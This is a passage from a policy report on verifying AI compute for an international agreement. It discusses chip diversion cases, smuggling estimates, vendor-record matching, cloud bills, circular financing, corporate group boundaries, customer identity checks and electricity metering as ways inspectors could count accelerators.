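Megaspeed split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and soon became Nvidia's largest buyer in South-East Asia. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* used ImportGenius, a commercial database of trade records, to find nearly $2 billion of purchases by a Malaysian subsidiary. Bloomberg later used Malaysian and Indonesian customs data to find that Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 chips, between 2023 and November 2025.

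Megaspeed imported the equivalent of about 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's staff visited its data centres and catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000. The missing 50,000 chips, or 37% of the imports, were worth about $1.7 billion at Megaspeed's average price. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the research institute Epoch AI, concluded that most of them seemed to be from Nvidia's recent Blackwell generation.

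Nvidia said it had found no evidence of diversion, and Megaspeed said it complied with all applicable laws, including US export controls. The missing chips could have been in transit, in storage or in buildings that Nvidia did not visit, and the customs total may run to a later date than Nvidia's count. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of the missing chips reached China. Renting chips abroad to Chinese customers was generally legal at the time, so having such customers does not explain where Megaspeed's hardware went.

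The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, when its monitoring of possible chip transshipment turned up suspicious activity, according to an official statement summarised in *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026). In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its "no-sell" list in June, the same month US and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation. The statement, dated 16 November 2026, announced no charges and gave no number of missing chips.

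This sequence is close to what an AI inspector would do: notice an anomaly, ask the vendor for its records, then go and look. The case also shows a weakness in relying on vendors, because a vendor that earns billions of dollars from a customer has a stake in what its records reveal, whether or not it interferes with an investigation. AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026) reported that Nvidia contacted the Commerce Department's investigators directly in August 2025 and asked for a meeting. House Democrats are now asking whether Nvidia interfered with the case. BIS replied that it conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book", and Nvidia said that it consults officials to answer questions and request guidance.

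A landlord can be another source. Bain Capital's data-centre business, which had housed some of Megaspeed's equipment, ended the company's tenancy, according to Tom's Hardware. A lease shows how much space and power a tenant has reserved, which is much harder to misstate than the number of chips in a warehouse because the landlord knows the building.

### Other cases and the records behind them

The largest prosecution concerns Super Micro servers. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2026, summarises an indictment of a Super Micro co-founder, a manager in its Taiwan office and a broker. Prosecutors allege that the three used a South-East Asian company ("Company-1" in the indictment) to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million of these went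 to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

These figures are allegations, although the broker, Willy Sun, agreed to plead guilty to four counts in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). The co-founder, Wally Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and the Taiwan manager remains at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia.

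If the allegations are true, most of the paperwork would have passed a simple check, because Company-1 really ordered the servers, paid for them and received them in South-East Asia. Prosecutors say that the defendants and Company-1's executives prepared false documents naming Company-1 as the end user to get Super Micro to approve the sales, and that the defendants later deceived inspectors during physical inspections. But according to a passage of the indictment that Epoch AI quotes, Company-1 "did not have the capacity to store or use" so many servers. A seller that had followed the BIS advice on power, cooling and space would have had reason to question this, unless it simply accepted the customer's answer.

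In smaller cases, other records conflicted with the buyer's story:

- In Tampa, the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges against four people. Prosecutors allege that a company called Janford Realtor acted as the buyer. It had never completed a property deal, and an estate agent has no obvious use for accelerators.
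- In Los Angeles, shipments carried papers for Malaysia or Singapore. The papers appeared valid when the goods left the United States, because those destinations did not then require a licence. Only a record from further along the route could have shown that the goods did not stay there.
- In Houston, prosecutors allege that workers in a warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with those of a brand that does not exist.
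- In Taiwan, prosecutors indicted nine people in August 2026 and allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips entered China.

The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes another federal case, involving an alleged plan to send millions of dollars' worth of chips to China through Thailand. Court documents are stronger evidence than press reports, but prosecutors choose cases they expect to win, so the cases cannot show how common each method of concealment is.

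Investigators can also work from the buyer's end. Chinese tax invoices for about 300 servers, worth $92 million in total, named the Chinese company Sharetronic. That is about $307,000 per server, a plausible price for a machine with eight high-end accelerators, given that eight H100s cost about $250,000 in 2025. Such an invoice shows that someone sold the servers in China, but not how they got there. Buyers have a reason to get invoices because they usually cannot claim a purchase against their taxes without one, but these records would help an inspector only if the tax office cooperated.

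C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks through public records, combined Chinese government documents, South-East Asian trade data and company registers. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million in about six months. The average price was about $30,000 per chip, close to the normal price of an H100. These purchases were part of much larger contracts, so a search for chip contracts would have missed them.

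C4ADS says its totals almost certainly understate the traffic, because it counted only chips that the documents named explicitly. The $13.4 million total would buy about 430 H100s at 2025 prices, a tiny fraction of the number that other researchers think has reached China. Public documents can therefore prove that a route exists, but they are a poor basis for estimating how much hardware has travelled along it.

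### How much the records miss

Epoch AI estimated that smugglers took 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and about a third of China's. It combines a supply-side and a demand-side estimate, with more weight on the supply side. For the supply side, Epoch AI added up the public allegations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated claims and increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000. For the demand side, it multiplied the estimated number of Chinese black-market sellers by the amount each one sold, which gave a median of about 700,000.

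The agreement between the two methods is encouraging, but it depends on rough assumptions. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged total, and no court has ruled on the amount in either. The supply-side estimate also needs a detection rate, the share of smuggling that becomes public. Epoch AI put this at about 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%, and based the central figure partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. It says the evidence does not let it choose confidently within that range. Other researchers have reached similar totals, but one of those estimates builds on another, and Epoch AI's demand-side method borrows from the same work.

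If the estimate is roughly right, inspectors under an AI agreement would face from the start hundreds of thousands of accelerators whose owners had already taken steps to keep them out of official records. The inspectors' detection rate might be better than Epoch AI's, because owners would have to register their clusters, and export officials today have no such register to compare with sales. This would depend on whether the countries holding the smuggled chips joined the agreement and enforced it.

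The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a more direct test of matching. Governments declare their trade in listed chemicals to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and in principle every declared export should match a declared import. For 2023, governments listed 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals, many of which have ordinary industrial uses (OPCW, 2025). Of these transfers, 807 were large enough to require a declaration, and 567 of the 807 (70%), involving 89 countries, did not match.

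Most of these mismatches in chemical trade declarations probably have mundane causes. Governments declare annual national totals for each chemical and trading partner (Stimson Center, *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows*, 2022), so they cannot easily match individual shipments. They also had not agreed on what "import" and "export" meant. According to the WTO, the treaty's members adopted a decision to harmonise their reporting in 2008, yet the mismatches persist. With so many false alarms, an inspector would struggle to notice a real diversion.

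Schedule 1, the treaty's strictest category, has a far better record. It covers chemical weapons and some of their immediate precursors, and both governments must give notice of each transfer in advance. In 2023, both sides reported 28 of the 29 transfers, and the receiving country alone reported the other. The sample is small, and a few rare shipments are easier to record well than hundreds, but the contrast suggests that an AI agreement should record accelerators by consignment and serial number, with the seller and the buyer each reporting separately. Annual totals would probably reproduce the chemical treaty's difficulties.

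Accelerators should be easier to match than chemicals. They come in whole units with serial numbers, they are not mixed into other products, and a few suppliers account for most sales. But they are much easier to resell, and an owner can move $1 million worth in a few crates.

### The developer's 41,200 accelerators

In this invented example, a developer declares that it owns 40,000 accelerators. The inspector asks every known vendor for its sales to the developer and its affiliates over the past several years, and the vendors' records show 41,200 sold.

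| Line | Accelerators |
|---|---|
| Shipped, according to vendors | 41,200 |
| Returned to vendors as faulty | −450 |
| Spares in storage | −250 |
| **Expected in use** | **40,500** |
| Declared as owned | −40,000 |
| **Residual** | **500** |

The inspector should confirm each explanation with an independent record. Vendors log the serial numbers of returned faulty units, so the 450 returns are easy to check. If the vendor replaced those units under warranty, the replacements are already among the 41,200. The 250 spares need a visit, because a spare accelerator works as well as any other and 250 would be enough for 15 clusters of 16. The inspector might seal the storeroom or return without notice to check that the spares are still there.

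That leaves 500 accelerators that the developer bought but did not declare. With serial numbers, the inspector knows which machines these are, when they left the vendor and where the carrier delivered them. Some may be waiting for installation in an unfinished building, and others may have gone to a subsidiary or a buyer of used equipment. The documents can narrow the search, but someone then has to visit the delivery addresses and count the accelerators.

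Without serial numbers, the inspector might not even know how large the problem is. Suppose 300 of the 40,000 declared accelerators do not appear in any vendor's records. Perhaps the developer bought them second-hand, or perhaps it invented them. The difference between the totals is still 500, but 800 of the vendors' machines are now missing from the declaration, and the other 300 need tracing to a different seller. Comparing the lists in both directions reveals this:

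*Shipped but not declared = 41,200 − 700 − 39,700 = 800*

*Declared but not shipped = 40,000 − 39,700 = 300*

In the original case, the residual of 500 accelerators is 1.25% of the owned fleet and would have cost about $16 million, well below the $43 million threshold used by the developer's financial auditor. Running all year, they would supply 4.38 million accelerator-hours. If each is equivalent to an H100, that is enough for about 15 training runs at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations.

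## Cloud bills, payments in kind and affiliated companies

The fictional developer rents 60,000 of its 100,000 accelerators and has no delivery notes or warranties for them. Its main record of them is the bill from its cloud providers. An inspector can work out fairly exactly how many accelerator-hours the developer rented from a detailed bill. The total amount billed is a much weaker guide, and some developers get computing without receiving a bill at all.

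### From contract to bill

Most large cloud contracts combine several ways of paying. With committed spending, the customer promises to spend a certain amount over a period, usually in return for a discount. It can often spend the money on storage and other services too, so the commitment alone is poor evidence of accelerator use. With reserved capacity, the provider sets aside particular machines and the customer pays for them whether or not it uses them. With on-demand use, the customer pays by the hour for whatever machines are available.

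A developer that needs thousands of accelerators can rarely count on renting them on demand. In *The Great GPU Shortage*, the research firm SemiAnalysis compared renting a cluster to buying drugs.

Providers used to bill in their own formats, which made bills hard to compare. The FinOps Foundation, which promotes good practice in managing cloud spending, supports FOCUS, an open format that fixes this. FOCUS's *FinOps Open Cost and Usage Specification* (2026), now at version 1.4, defines the columns of a standard bill. The table shows how one line might look for the fictional developer, using invented values.

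| Column | Example | Use to an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Account and sub-account | Research team B | Which part of the company rented the machines |
| Service provider, host and invoice issuer | A reseller, using another company's data centre | Whether a middleman is involved |
| Region | Northern Europe | Where to look for the machines |
| Machine type | Server with eight H100s | Type and number of accelerators |
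| Quantity | 744,000 machine-hours | How much the customer rented |
| Contracted price | $21.92 per machine-hour | Converting money into hours |
| Reservation status | Used | Whether the machines were running |
| Invoice number | January invoice | Matching the line to a bank payment |

This line covers 1,000 servers for the whole of January. Each server has eight accelerators, so the 744,000 machine-hours are 5.95 million accelerator-hours, which cost about $16.3 million. An inspector who read the quantity as accelerator-hours would miss seven-eighths of the computing. FOCUS's *SKU Price Details* has a field for the number of GPUs in each machine, which prevents this mistake.

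Version 1.4 can also link each line of usage to a line on an invoice, so an inspector can then look for a matching payment in the bank's records. This is a three-way match in which the usage record replaces the delivery receipt.

The format has limits as a cross-check because its designers wanted to help customers control their costs. Providers choose whether to adopt it, and several of the most useful columns are mandatory only under certain conditions. For example, one preview version of Microsoft's export lacks the standard columns for reservations and machine details, according to its documentation, although a user can rebuild them from Microsoft's own columns. Customers can also attach their own labels to each charge, so a label such as "medical imaging" is only the developer's description, even though it appears on the provider's bill.

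An agreement could require providers to fill in the columns that inspectors need and send the billing file directly to the inspectors. AI cloud companies could probably do this without much trouble, since some, such as Nebius, already give customers bills with many of these fields.

### Reserved, running and busy hours

The accelerator-hours counted so far are reserved hours, meaning hours for which the provider has set an accelerator aside. In a running hour, the customer has started the machine. In a busy hour, the accelerator is calculating.

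Bills can separate reserved hours from running hours. FOCUS's *Capacity Reservation Status* marks each charge as used or unused, and the specification requires providers to list the unused part of any commitment as a charge. Amazon's usage reports also label the two differently, according to Broadcom's *Capacity Reservation Usage Reporting*. Bills do not normally show how many of the running hours the machines were busy, so an inspector would need data from the machines, such as logs of how hard each accelerator was working.

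Suppose the fictional developer reserved all 525.6 million hours but left 5% of them unused, and its accelerators were busy for 70% of the time they were running:

| | Accelerator-hours (million) |
|---|---|
| Reserved | 525.6 |
| Running | 499.3 |
| Busy | 349.5 |

The provider can confirm that the 26.3 million hours went unused, the equivalent of 3,000 accelerators standing idle all year. Nothing on the bill shows that the other 149.8 million hours were idle. A developer could claim that its machines were waiting for data when they were running an undeclared experiment, and the bill would be the same. An inspector should therefore start from reserved hours and make the developer account for every hour it claims was idle.

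### Converting dollars into accelerators

If an inspector has only the total paid, the calculation is:

*Accelerator-hours = amount paid for accelerators ÷ price per accelerator-hour*

The result depends heavily on the hourly price. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October an index of completed rentals was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At $2.74, the fictional developer's 525.6 million hours would cost $1,440 million, a little over half of the $2,600 million that its cash table lists under computing.

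If the inspector knows that the developer paid $1,440 million but knows only that the price was between $2.50 and $3.00 per accelerator-hour, the payment would fit anything from 54,800 to 65,800 accelerators running all year. That range spans 11,000 accelerators, more than 20 times the 500 missing from the developer's owned fleet. To notice 500 missing accelerators among 60,000, the inspector would have to know the average price to within about two cents an hour.

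Public prices are much less precise than that. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found H100s renting for anywhere from $1.38 an hour on the cheapest marketplaces to $12.29 on the most expensive large clouds. The table shows how many accelerators $1,440 million would rent for a year at each price.

| Price per hour | Source of price | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| $1.38 | Lowest in IntuitionLabs' range | 119,100 |
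| $2.74 | Completed rentals, EconoTimes | 60,000 |
| $3.53 | Median advertised price, EconoTimes | 46,600 |
| $12.29 | Highest in IntuitionLabs' range | 13,400 |

A large developer would not pay the highest of these prices, but it might well pay one that no public index records. SemiAnalysis tracks rental terms from on-demand to five years, and a developer that signed a three-year contract in 2024 would still be paying 2024 prices. The price may also include storage, networking and support. The inspector therefore needs the contract price, and a provider that can supply it can usually supply the hours too.

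A payment alone can be a misleading guide to how much computing a company rents. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, which now builds AI models as well as rockets, $1.25 billion a month for data-centre capacity until May 2029, with a lower fee for the first two months. At $2.74 an hour each, that monthly fee would rent about 625,000 H100s. But AESOP Academy (2026) gives an estimate of 220,000 accelerators for Colossus 1, SpaceX's first large data centre near Memphis. If Anthropic were renting only those, it would be paying about $7.78 an hour for each.

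Part of the explanation is that the contract covers capacity at both Colossus and its successor, Colossus II, according to the passage of SpaceX's prospectus that Willison (2026) quoted. Some of the accelerators may also be newer and more expensive than H100s. An outsider cannot confirm the explanation from the monthly payment, but could do so immediately from a bill listing machine types and hours.

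The $45 billion total overstates what Anthropic has promised to buy, because either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. The firm commitment at any time is about $3.75 billion. The same caution applies to larger totals, such as the roughly $800 billion of computing commitments that *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) took from Anthropic's prospectus. An inspector should therefore compare declarations with the computing hours a provider has already supplied.

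### Developers that own their cloud

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated how much computing five leading developers used in December 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory rent almost nothing because their parent companies own huge amounts of hardware, so they can do their computing without a bill from an outside supplier.

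It is harder for outsiders to estimate the computing used by AI laboratories that belong to larger companies. Epoch AI's 90% range for Google DeepMind runs from about 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The width of that range, about 1.5 million, exceeds the 1.19 million that Epoch AI estimates for all of Anthropic's use. Epoch AI attributes the wide ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta to uncertainty about how their parent companies divide computing between their laboratories, cloud customers and other AI work.

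Inspectors could try subtraction:

*Hours used inside the group = hours available − hours billed to outside customers − unsold hours*

Customers can confirm the hours billed to them, which gives the inspector some independent evidence. But no outsider can confirm the unsold hours, so a developer could report hours as unsold when its researchers had used them. This problem arises at Colossus II, where, according to its prospectus, SpaceX was training its own model, Grok 5, while also selling capacity in the same building.

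Tax rules may help when a laboratory and its cloud division are in different countries. Most tax offices expect affiliated companies to charge each other roughly what unrelated companies would pay, and to document how they set the price. A multinational therefore often has internal invoices or cost-sharing records. These are still the group's own records, but it has already submitted some of them to a tax office, so changing them later would be risky.

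### Computing paid for with shares or credits

Developers can also pay for computing without cash, for example with credits that a cloud provider gives them in exchange for new shares. If the fictional developer received $500 million of credits this way, they would buy 182 million accelerator-hours at $2.74 an hour, or about 20,800 accelerators for a year. No payment would appear in the bank records, so the analysis of cash sources and uses would miss both the investment and the computing. The usage should still be on the provider's bill, because FOCUS has a category for credits and can record prices in units other than money. The new shares would also appear in the developer's share register.

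A supplier can also give shares to its customer. In October 2025 AMD, which makes accelerators, announced that OpenAI would deploy 6 gigawatts of its chips. In the deal, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each, in stages, as deployment proceeds and AMD's share price reaches certain targets. At $200 a share, the full amount would be worth $32 billion. OpenAI would pay for the chips in cash and get part of the cost back in shares, so the invoiced price would be higher than what it really paid. AMD's reported revenue would also be misleading, because US accounting rules generally treat shares given to a customer as a discount, which lowers revenue.

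Suppliers also invest cash in their customers. Amazon and Google, for example, have both invested in Anthropic and rent computing to it. A supplier that owns part of its customer may have reasons to charge it more or less than the market price. If an investor charged the fictional developer $2.00 an hour, the 60,000 rented accelerators would cost $1,051 million a year. An inspector who assumed the market price of $2.74 would expect only 43,800 accelerators, so the developer could declare that number and hide the other 16,200.

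Invoices that list hours would prevent this mistake if the supplier reported the hours accurately. In a circular deal, where the supplier has invested in its customer, it has a reason to misreport them, because its investment would lose value if inspectors found a violation.

These arrangements are now widespread enough to worry central banks. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area was increasingly likely to spread. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reported the Bank's estimate that the largest cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year. The Bank is concerned about financial losses and does not discuss hidden research, but an inspector would trace money through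 the same network of companies.

### Data centres in separate companies

Large developers increasingly use separate companies to finance their data centres. Typically, outside investors and lenders put money into a new company, which buys the buildings or accelerators and leases them to the developer. The lenders can seize the assets if the developer stops paying, and the developer keeps some or all of the debt off its own balance sheet.

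In October 2025 Meta formed a joint venture with funds managed by the investment company Blue Owl to finance Hyperion, a large data-centre site in Louisiana. The funds took 80% and Meta kept 20%. The joint venture would develop the buildings and their power and cooling equipment at a cost of about $27 billion, and Meta would lease them. The same month, the press reported a similar plan by xAI, the developer that later became part of SpaceX. A separate company would raise about $20 billion, partly from Nvidia, to buy Nvidia accelerators and rent them to xAI for five years.

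Under an arrangement like xAI's, an inspector who asked Nvidia for its sales to xAI might miss the accelerators, because a company with another name bought them. The inspector would also need to ask who was leasing them. Promises to pay for such leases can be very large and may not count as debt. Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, reported that the Bank's $4 trillion estimate of the largest cloud companies' total exposure included leases, purchase commitments and guarantees that do not appear on their balance sheets.

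Double counting is also a risk. The financing company that owns a set of accelerators, the data-centre operator that hosts them and the developer that uses them may all declare them, and adding up the three declarations would triple the true number. The simplest solution is to record an owner, an operator and a user for each serial number, and to count each serial number once.

### Which companies a declaration should cover

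Accounting rules already define which companies belong to a group. A parent company prepares consolidated accounts, which combine its own figures with those of every company it controls, as if they were a single business. Under the international standard, IFRS 10, a parent controls another company if it can direct that company's main activities, gains or loses from its results, and can use its power to affect those results. Under US rules, control usually means holding a majority of the votes, but an additional test applies to companies, such as many financing vehicles, where voting rights don't determine who is in charge.

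When accountants consolidate a group's accounts, they remove transactions between its companies. If a group's cloud division charges its laboratory $1 billion, the charge disappears from the published accounts, since the group as a whole has neither earned nor spent anything. An inspector would therefore need the ledgers from before consolidation, which auditors also use.

A declaration that covered only one legal entity would be easy to evade. The fictional developer's bank records included a $90 million payment to a foreign subsidiary, enough to rent 3,750 accelerators for a year at $2.74 an hour each. The developer's own declaration could leave out these accelerators and still be accurate. A group-wide declaration would have to include them, and the inspector could ask the subsidiary's cloud providers for bills.

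Even a declaration covering the whole consolidated group would be too narrow. Meta did not consolidate the Hyperion joint venture, although it would be the tenant of the whole site. Companies also don't consolidate most businesses in which they own a minority stake, and usually report the investment as a single line. For AI research, a better test would be who can decide what runs on the accelerators. The declaration could cover every company the developer controls, plus any outside company that provides it with computing or does AI research on its behalf. Inspectors could check lease agreements, loan documents and lists of payments to related companies for names missing from the declaration.

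The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues partly avoids the problem because its register covers every cluster above the size limit, whoever owns it. Inspectors could compare that register with the developers' group-wide declarations and ask who uses any cluster that no developer has claimed.

### Checking who the customer is

A developer could also do restricted research on accelerators rented under another name. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, renting 1,000 H100s for the roughly 12 days they need to reach the draft treaty's training limit would cost about $790,000. A shell company could pay that without attracting much attention, so the inspector would depend on the cloud provider to know who its customers are.

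Banks in most countries must verify their customers' identities and find out who ultimately owns corporate customers. Cloud providers have had fewer such duties. US companies may not do business with people or organisations under sanctions, so large providers check customers' names against government lists, but the sanctions rules do not require them to establish who owns every customer. An ordinary customer can often open an account with an email address and a payment card, although anyone reserving 1,000 accelerators would normally have to sign a contract.

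In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers, including the owners of corporate customers, and to keep details such as their addresses, sources of payment and the IP addresses they connected from. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks. By the end of 2025 the department had not issued a final rule, and President Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reporting requirement for AI training, but not the 2021 order that called for identity checks.

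BIS (2026) presented the export rule that took effect in November 2026 as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip exports. The rule limits computing for customers based in China and certain other countries to about 760 H100s, whether in a single data centre or across several that share work over a network. Morrison Foerster explained that the rule also applies when a data centre changes its use after the original sale, and that centres already serving such customers at this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

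To comply, data-centre operators will have to know how much computing each large customer uses across linked sites and where its ultimate parent company is headquartered. An inspector would want much the same information. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) already advised exporters to trace the ultimate owners of their customers.

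The new rule would not reveal an American developer renting from an American cloud through an American shell company, because none of them is based in a country the rule covers. An AI agreement would need identity checks for domestic customers too, and a much lower threshold. It could require providers to add up the use of all customers with the same owner, so that nobody could stay below the threshold by opening several accounts. Resellers would need the same duties, because the company that owns the machines may know only the reseller's name.

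## Electricity bills and metered power

The fictional developer gets no cloud bill for the 40,000 accelerators it owns, but it must buy electricity to run them. An inspector can use the utility's records to estimate how many accelerators were running. The estimate is much rougher than a count of serial numbers, because an accelerator draws almost ten times as much power when it is busy as when it is idle.

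### What a utility records

A large customer's meter normally records the energy used in each 15- or 30-minute interval, and the monthly bill adds up these readings. Grid operators take readings from large sites every few seconds to balance supply and demand. Some substations also have instruments called phasor measurement units, which take 30 or more readings a second.

The customer can't easily change its electricity bills or meter records. The utility owns the meter, seals it and usually reads it remotely. It also buys or generates the electricity it sells, so a false reading would leave a gap in its own accounts. Meters for large customers are typically accurate to within 0.5%, so almost all of the uncertainty is about what the energy was used for.

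The utility's contract also states the most power the site may draw. The 40,000 accelerators and their cooling would need about 61 MW at full power, so a site with a 30 MW connection could not run them all. Investigators used the same kind of mismatch in the Megaspeed case.

### From energy to accelerators

The conversion has five terms:

*Energy = accelerators × server power per accelerator × average load × overhead factor × hours*

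**Server power per accelerator.** According to Nvidia's datasheet, a DGX H100 server with eight H100s draws at most about 10.2 kW, or 1.275 kW per accelerator. The board that holds the eight accelerators typically draws 5.6 kW, about half of that, according to Nvidia's *HGX H100 PCF Summary*. Processors, fans and networking use most of the rest. An inspector who divided metered power by the H100's own 0.7 kW rating, instead of 1.275 kW, would overestimate the number of accelerators by about 80%.

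**Average load.** This is the servers' average power over the year as a share of their maximum.

The **overhead factor**, which engineers call power usage effectiveness (PUE), is the site's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computers. A factor of 1.2 means that cooling, power conversion and everything else use 20% as much energy as the computers do.

If the developer declares an 80% load and an overhead factor of 1.2, its annual bill should be:

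*40,000 × 1.275 kW × 0.80 × 1.2 × 8,760 hours ≈ 429 GWh*

An inspector would work backwards from the 429 GWh to the number of accelerators. The table shows how many accelerators would be consistent with that electricity use if the inspector were unsure of one or more terms in the calculation.

| What the inspector is unsure of | Assumed range | Accelerators that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Meter reading | ±0.5% | 39,800 to 40,200 |
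| Overhead factor | 1.1 to 1.3 | 36,900 to 43,600 |
| Average load | 70% to 90% | 35,600 to 45,700 |
| Load and overhead together | Both ranges above | 32,800 to 49,900 |

Average load matters most, and the inspector would have to know it to within one percentage point to notice the 500 extra accelerators found in the vendors' records.

### Recent measurements of overhead and load

Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) put the industry's average overhead factor at 1.52, although new large sites routinely report 1.3 or lower. If the developer's site had the average factor, 429 GWh would power only 31,600 accelerators. Operators often publish one average for all their data centres, which is little help in checking a single building. In the European Union, sites whose computers need at least 500 kW, enough for about 390 H100s, have to report their energy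 use each year. eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs its border and justice databases, charted the overhead factors reported for 2024. Operators supply these figures themselves, but an inspector could check them by adding a second meter where power enters the computer halls.

Load is harder to establish. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) measured the power draw of H100 servers ten times a second during training, fine-tuning and serving, then used the results to simulate whole data centres for a year. In the simulations, the computers drew at most 73% of their rated power when training and 80% when serving users, even with every server occupied. When jobs occupied 80% of the servers on average, the average loads were 59% and 66%.

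These results suggest that the developer's declared 80% is high, though not impossible. The test servers had only four accelerators each, and one of the training jobs kept moving data to and from slower memory, so a developer with carefully tuned software might reach a higher load. But if the true load were 60%, the same 429 GWh would be enough to run 53,300 accelerators. A developer could therefore hide 13,300 accelerators by overstating the load on the other 40,000.

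Estimates of power use remain uncertain even with detailed activity logs. Li (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Flexibility*, had hourly activity records for 155,410 accelerators of various types at the Chinese company Alibaba over 185 days, but no power readings. Li estimated their average power demand at 55.8 MW, with a range of 45.7 to 69.1 MW. Much of that range comes from not knowing how much power each type of accelerator draws at a given level of activity.

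### Metering the racks

The best way to narrow the range is to measure load directly with meters on the racks, which some AI data centres already have. In an experiment described in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026), the cloud company Nebius supplied rack readings every 20 seconds and every minute, and the researchers used them to check the power figures reported by the accelerators. If an inspector metered a sample of the developer's racks and found a load between 79% and 81%, the 429 GWh would correspond to 39,500 to 40,500 accelerators. The inspector would have to choose the racks at random, because the developer could otherwise run the sampled racks harder than the others.

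If every declared rack had a meter, the inspector would no longer need to estimate the load:

*Unexplained energy = energy entering the computer halls − energy used by declared racks*

If the 500 undeclared accelerators were in the same halls and ran at 80% load, they would use about 4.5 GWh a year, or 1.25% of the energy used by the declared racks. That is larger than the error of a good meter. If they were in another building, this test would miss them, and the inspector would need that building's bill.

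Rack meters could also test whether a developer's machines were idle when it said they were, as in the 149.8 million hours that could not be verified from the cloud bill. Vercellino and colleagues found that a server with four H100s drew about 0.42 kW when idle and 2.8 kW when serving many users. At those rates, the developer's rented servers would have used about 260 GWh if its claim were true and about 350 GWh if the machines had been busy during those hours. The difference would be smaller if the machines were waiting for data in the middle of a job, because waiting machines draw more power than machines with no work. The readings would have to come from the cloud provider, which pays for the electricity.

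### Why energy is a poor measure of computing

Even a perfect count of accelerators does not show how much computing they did. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy that an Nvidia A100, an older accelerator, used per arithmetic operation. This energy varied about 25-fold, from 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, mostly because of how compactly the numbers were stored. It also depends on the data, since multiplying by zero, for example, takes less energy.

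A developer could exploit this by doing its declared work cheaply and using the energy it saved for hidden work. The most it could hide is roughly:

*Hidden operations = (declared operations × uncertainty in energy per operation + uncertainty in idle energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation*

The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. The researchers tested the trick with pairs of jobs that used the same total energy. In the most successful pair, the cheating run did all the declared operations plus hidden work equal to 41% of what the machine could have done in the whole period. Their theoretical limit was 116%, which is above 100% because the hidden work may use a more compact format that runs faster.

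Extra checks would lower the limit to 5.9%, but the inspector would have to, among other things, re-run the declared work on trusted hardware, know the accelerator's clock speed (which nobody can yet verify from outside) and assume that the hidden work resembled an ordinary AI model. The experiments covered only one type of accelerator. The hidden operations that used the least energy were multiplications by zero, which accomplish nothing, so a real violator could probably hide less work than the 116% limit suggests. Still, total energy is a weak check on undeclared work by declared machines.

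### Telling training from serving customers

In large training runs, thousands of accelerators calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. Their combined power draw rises and falls with each cycle. Scher and Thiergart quote Meta's report that training its Llama 3.1 405B model caused swings of tens of megawatts across a data centre. User requests arrive at irregular times, so serving them does not produce this cycle.

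Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested whether a meter on the whole site could pick out the power cycle of AI training (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026). They simulated a site's power and wrote a program that follows the cycle as it speeds up or slows down. In five-minute recordings, the program detected at least 96% of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter had to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

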